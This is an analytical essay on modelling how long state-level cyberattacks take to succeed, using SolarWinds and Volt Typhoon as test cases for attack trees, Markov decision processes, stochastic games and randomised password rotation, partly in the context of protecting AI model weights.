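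RAND's limits make it possible to calculate how long copying the weights would take, but RAND doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need to reach them or how quickly a developer would respond. Anthropic's 2025 announcement doesn't estimate the time to compromise either. Developers have a reason to keep some details secret, and RAND itself recommends treating details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive. A developer could still publish the ratio of the copying time at its limit to the average response time it measured in drills, without revealing either number. If response times are exponentially distributed, a ratio of 5 would mean that about 0.7% of detectable thefts would finish before the developer responded. The developer would also have to say whether the copying time is for the whole file or for the smallest part worth stealing.

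## SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon: whether the models fit patient state attackers

RAND wrote its two highest security levels with state attackers in mind, and a state can wait. The thief in the previous section works without a break until the copy is complete or the defender cuts the connection. Two real state operations went differently. Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and a Chinese state group that researchers call Volt Typhoon has had access to American water, energy and telecommunications networks for years.

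### A backdoor in a signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a network-monitoring program that many US government agencies used. The intruders got into the system that builds Orion and made it add a backdoor, SUNBURST. Customers then installed SUNBURST as part of an update that carried SolarWinds' digital signature.

SolarWinds' first timeline, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, begins in September 2019, and Cybersecurity Dive gives the exact days. SolarWinds later reported that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, which dates the breach to January 2019 or earlier. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the same date and attributes the breach to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

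| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The intruders enter SolarWinds' network |
| 4 September 2019 | Earliest activity in the company's first timeline |
| 12 September 2019 | First known test of inserting code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | The intruders start inserting SUNBURST |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases versions that contain it |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems |
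| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive the next day, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them.

### Volt Typhoon from 2019 to 2026

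The main official source on Volt Typhoon is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA, the FBI and other partners. The agencies had seen signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026) begins its account only in mid-2021. The latest evidence is in *Silent Train* (2026), where the telecommunications company Lumen describes how the group hides its connections behind chains of hacked routers and other devices.

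| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2019 or before | Volt Typhoon has access to some networks |
| May 2023 | Microsoft and several governments publicly describe the group |
| November 2023 | Lumen first sees consistent use of the Silent Train chains |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | US authorities disrupt an older network of hacked routers that the group used |
| February 2024 | CISA and its partners publish their findings |
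| October 2026 | Lumen publishes its own, after notifying hundreds of victims over three years |

The group keeps its access for a long time but makes short visits. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group can build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions last about four hours on average. According to *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026), the intruders often stay inside a target for only hours or minutes, erase their traces and may return later through a different chain.

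Researchers also disagree about the group's goal, which an attack tree needs as its root. CISA and its partners concluded that the group's behaviour didn't fit traditional espionage and that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. Lumen's lead researcher told Zetter that the group also takes documents about military operations, and that its purpose is probably both espionage and disruption. The attack on some networks succeeded years ago if the root is "have access when a crisis comes", but it may never happen if the root is "shut down the water supply".

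### Where the assumptions fail

Every timed model measures time from the start of the attack, but nobody knows when these two attacks began. The SolarWinds intruders had 465 days before the company learned of them according to the first timeline, and about 700 according to the later one. The two starting dates given for Volt Typhoon are more than two years apart. GAO found that uneven data preservation had limited the evidence agencies could collect.

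The first leaf of the SolarWinds tree is uncertain too. SolarWinds considers the most likely explanations to be an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and deception such as phishing. In a complaint quoted by TechTarget, the US financial regulator, the SEC, identified a flaw in SolarWinds' remote-access system as the earliest confirmed way in, but said the intruders may have entered earlier by other means.

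The steps weren't memoryless either. After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for up to two weeks, according to the first public report on it, now on Google Cloud's website. An exponential leaf with a mean of ten days would give it an 18% chance of acting within two days. A customer who relied on that figure might think a two-day test of each update had a fair chance of exposing the backdoor, but the test would probably have shown nothing. This is easy to fix, because a clock guard can represent a planned delay.

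Dependence between steps is harder to repair. Volt Typhoon regularly steals the database that holds all of a Windows network's accounts and scrambled passwords. Once the group has cracked those passwords, many later steps become quick at the same time. The SolarWinds intruders created a similar dependence between victims, because one bad update can affect them all in the same week. If 100 organisations instead each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in this year, the chance that ten or more would suffer one would be about one in 13 million.

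Most of the models also assume that attackers start each step as soon as they can. The SolarWinds intruders tested their method in September 2019 but did not insert SUNBURST until 161 days later. They may have been finishing the backdoor or waiting for a good moment. Up to 18,000 customers then downloaded the infected update, and the intruders followed up on fewer than 100 of them, although some customers never installed the update and others ran it without an internet connection. In June 2020 the intruders removed their own code. None of the attack trees in the earlier sections includes a deliberate step backwards like this.

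Volt Typhoon moves slowly as well. At one water utility, it took nine months to reach four servers. CISA and its partners found that once the group has working accounts, it does very little except study the network. A leaf timed by the hours of work involved would make such an attack look far faster than it was.

A constant detection rate fits worst, because the rate in the SolarWinds attack was close to zero for months and then jumped everywhere at once. SolarWinds investigated two suspicious incidents at customers before December 2020 and did not find the backdoor in either case, even though two outside security companies helped with the first. The SEC alleged, in a case it dropped in 2025, that a SolarWinds executive had called one customer attack "very concerning" as early as June 2020. Once investigators knew what to look for, they could search every customer's network for it.

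Intruders can also lower the detection rate themselves. In some cases, Volt Typhoon may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to trigger alarms. Suppose an intruder visits for four hours every four months, and a detector needs 24 hours of activity on average to detect them. Those 24 hours take six visits, so detection takes about two years on average.

### The case against putting numbers on security

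Verendel made the general objection in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work from 1981 to 2008. He found little evidence that most methods gave valid results for systems in use. Researchers had rarely tested them against real data or each other, and had often taken their assumptions from other fields without checking that they held in security.

Later studies have done little to answer him. Kumar and colleagues compared their results for the software theft with those of other models, so any agreement could come from shared mistakes. Kriaa compared the Stuxnet model with a real attack, but the modelled and actual periods were measures of different things.

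Even with a better theory of validation, the attacker could still react. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from past failures because the pump doesn't respond to the estimate. If a developer sets an alarm for outgoing traffic above 100 Mbit/s, a thief who finds out will copy at 99. Volt Typhoon had started building Silent Train before US authorities disrupted its older network, and relied on it more heavily afterwards. Any rate estimated from the older network would then have described a method the group was abandoning. On this view, more data would not help, because a strategic opponent has no fixed rate for the analyst to discover.

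Data is also scarce. Even a random sample of ten perfectly recorded state attacks would give the probability of success by a given day only to within 43 percentage points at 95% confidence. Known cases aren't a random sample, and Lumen's lead researcher warns against treating Lumen's observations as a complete census of the group's activity.

Governments worry most that Volt Typhoon will use its access to disrupt a service, but none of these accounts reports that it has, so there may be no cases to study. If the rate of such attacks had been constant since early 2019, more than seven years without one would be compatible with a mean time to attack of anywhere from about two and a half years to infinity. The rate surely isn't constant, though, because it would rise sharply in a war over Taiwan.

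These objections are convincing when someone presents a mean time to compromise by a state as a measurement, but less so when an organisation uses a model to choose between two defences, since it has to make that choice with or without a model. Wideł (2019), in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*, points out that perfect security would take unlimited money and time. Arnold and colleagues similarly defend their calculations as answers to "what if" questions.

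### Replacing the random attacker with the best one

An analyst who doesn't know how an attacker will choose can assume that they choose as well as possible. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which someone makes choices. In each state s, the attacker picks an action a, which determines the probability p(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. The best chance of success from state s is

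V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

with V = 1 at the goal and V = 0 once the defender has caught the attacker. Software can start with V = 0 everywhere except at the goal and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

An attacker profile, like the shop thief's, fixes the attacker's choices in advance. The maximum in this formula is instead an upper limit for every attacker with the same actions and the same chances of success, however patient or clever they are. *Formal Analysis of Graphical Security Models* (Aslanyan, 2017) translates attack trees into Markov decision processes and adds queries about cost, such as the probability of success within a budget.

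Waiting can be one of the actions. Suppose that an intruder is already inside a network and needs an opening to reach the target, such as a careless administrator or a new software release. We assume these rates per day:

| Event | Dormant intruder | Active intruder |
|---|---|---|
| An opening appears by itself | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The intruder finds another opening | 0 | 0.02 |
| The defender detects the intruder | 0.001 | 0.05 |

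Using the opening takes five days of activity on average, so the intruder finishes at a rate of 0.2 per day and the defender detects them at 0.05. This last stage succeeds with probability 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 for both. The chances for the whole attack are

- always active: 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.30
- dormant until an opening appears: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) × 0.8 = 0.73

Searching triples the rate of openings but multiplies the detection rate by 50. The patient intruder is therefore more than twice as likely to succeed as one who searches, although a successful attack takes 95 days on average instead of about 17.

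If the intruder has a deadline, the best strategy depends on the time left, so the state has to include it. With these rates, the best strategy is to stay dormant until about 23 days before the deadline and then start searching.

| Time allowed | Always active | Dormant until an opening | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| 30 days | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| 90 days | 30% | 44% | 49% |
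| 1 year | 30% | 71% | 72% |
| No deadline | 30% | 73% | 73% |

A model that includes only an always-active intruder gives nearly the correct risk for the first month but less than half the correct risk for the first year. Its risk curve has also flattened by day 90, so a defender could conclude that an intruder who hasn't succeeded by then is no longer a threat.

Estimating detection times from records of past intrusions would encourage the same mistake. If half of all intruders are patient, they make up only 28% of the ones the defender catches, so the estimates would mostly reflect active intruders.

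### When the defender also chooses

A Markov decision process has one decision-maker, so the defender's behaviour is still fixed. Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker (2016), in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, translate attack-defence trees into stochastic games with two players. In a state that belongs to the attacker, the value is the maximum over the attacker's actions, as before. In a state that belongs to the defender, it is the minimum over the defender's actions:

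V(s) = min_d Σ p(s, d, s′) × V(s′)

Aslanyan and colleagues use trees that specify the order of actions and let either player's choice depend on what has already happened. This removes two weaknesses of the shop model, in which the thief could bribe an employee before identifying one and the shop chose all its defences in advance. Their software extends PRISM-games, a model checker for such games. It can check whether a defender can keep the attacker's chance of success below a given limit and, if so, produce a strategy for doing it. It also handles trade-offs between probability and cost. They apply it to a system that manages goods with RFID tags, much like the shop's.

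The shop thief's chances of success show why the order matters. Suppose the thief has time either to send false tags, which works half the time, or to find and bribe an employee, which works 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, but not both. The shop can afford to block only one of these routes.

| Order of choices | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|
| The shop chooses first and the thief finds out | 50% |
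| The thief chooses first and the shop reacts in time | 0% |
| Neither knows the other's choice | 26% |

In the first case, the shop should block bribery because false tags are slightly less likely to work. In the last case, it should choose at random, with a 47% chance of blocking false tags. Both routes then succeed 26% of the time, so the thief would benefit from knowing the shop's actual choice but not from knowing its probabilities.

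This result doesn't require an estimate of the thief's preferences, which answers part of the objection about strategic opponents, but it still requires the 50% and the 56%. The game also gives no durations, because it specifies the order of moves but not the number of days between them.

### Changing passwords at random times

Volt Typhoon stole credentials from the same networks repeatedly, probably because passwords change and old copies lose their value. In one network, the group probably copied the account database from three servers over four years. In another, it copied the database twice in nine months. How long each copy stays useful depends on when the defender changes the passwords.

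In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues study this kind of contest as a game of "stealthy takeover". Two players compete for one resource, such as a set of passwords. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty, and neither can see who has control without moving. Each player's score is their share of time in control minus the penalties for their moves.

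Suppose that a company changes all its passwords every 30 days. An intruder who knows the schedule steals the new ones just after each change and has control nearly all the time. Now suppose that the company draws each interval from an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. It changes passwords equally often on average, but knowing the date of the last change no longer helps to predict the next. An intruder who steals the passwords every δ days has control for this share of the time:

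(1 − e^(−δ/30)) / (δ/30)

An intruder who steals the passwords once every 30 days has control 63% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires a theft every 6.4 days, which is nearly five times as many thefts, and each one gives the company another chance to notice.

Random timing also makes the contest less profitable for the intruder. If each theft costs the intruder the value of ten days of control, the net gain against the fixed schedule is 1 − 10/30, or 67% of the value of permanent control. Against random changes, the intruder does best by stealing the passwords about every 36 days, for a net gain of 30%.

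The advantage depends on the intruder being able to learn the schedule. An intruder who steals the passwords every 30 days without knowing when they change has control half the time on average if they change on a fixed schedule, and 63% of the time if they change at random. Volt Typhoon studies its targets' staff, security measures and login records before and after breaking in, so it seems safer to assume such a group can learn the schedule.

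The exponential distribution often describes attackers badly, but a defender can make the time to the next reset memoryless on purpose.

FlipIt assumes that a reset removes the intruder. If the group still controls the company's remote-access equipment, it can collect the new passwords as soon as employees use them, and the timing of the changes hardly matters. To remove the group, the company has to replace or clean every foothold at the same time.

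### Rankings, limits and dates

The dormant intruder example tests which results still hold when the assumptions are wrong. Suppose the defender can afford only one of two measures. Better alarms double the detection rate for active intruders, including during the last stage. Regular searches for hidden intruders raise the detection rate for dormant ones tenfold.

| Measure | Always active | Dormant until an opening | Best strategy |
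|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 73% | 73% |
| Better alarms | 15% | 61% | 61% |
| Regular searches | 30% | 40% | 40% |

A defender who tested the alarms and the searches against a simulated intruder who never rests would buy the alarms and conclude that the searches were useless. Yet the searches are much better against an intruder who chooses well. The ranking of defences therefore depends on the attacker assumed, and it is safer to assume the best possible attacker when the real one can adapt.

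This ranking also holds despite a large error in the rate at which openings appear, which is the rate a defender is least able to estimate. The searches remain the better choice whether openings appear every 23 days on average or every five years. Over the same range, a patient intruder's successful attack takes between 26 days and about 22 months on average if neither measure is in place. An analyst who knows only that the rate lies in this range can therefore recommend the searches with some confidence but can't usefully predict when an attack will succeed.

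An upper limit on the chance of success holds whichever of the tree's routes the attacker chooses, but it doesn't cover routes the tree leaves out. A customer drawing an attack tree in 2019 might well have left out a backdoor in a signed update from a trusted supplier. The computed limit would then have been lower than the real attacker's chance of success. An analyst should add a branch for unknown routes, even if its probability is a guess.

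The time needed to move data is a firmer limit, because it depends on the file size and connection speed, not on the intruder's intentions. Copying a terabyte in one four-hour visit takes a connection of about 560 Mbit/s. At 100 Mbit/s, the copy takes six visits. An intruder who came back every four months would finish after 20 months, well within the five years for which Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks. A cap on outgoing data therefore has to count the total over years, not just in one session. Even RAND's example cap for its fourth level, which counts the total over a year, would let an unnoticed intruder take a useful copy in under two and a half years.

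The models can't predict a calendar date for compromise in either case. For SolarWinds, an analyst would have had to predict how long the intruders would wait after a successful test. For Volt Typhoon, the date of a disruptive attack may depend on a political decision about Taiwan, and the technical steps determine only how soon after that decision the attack could begin.
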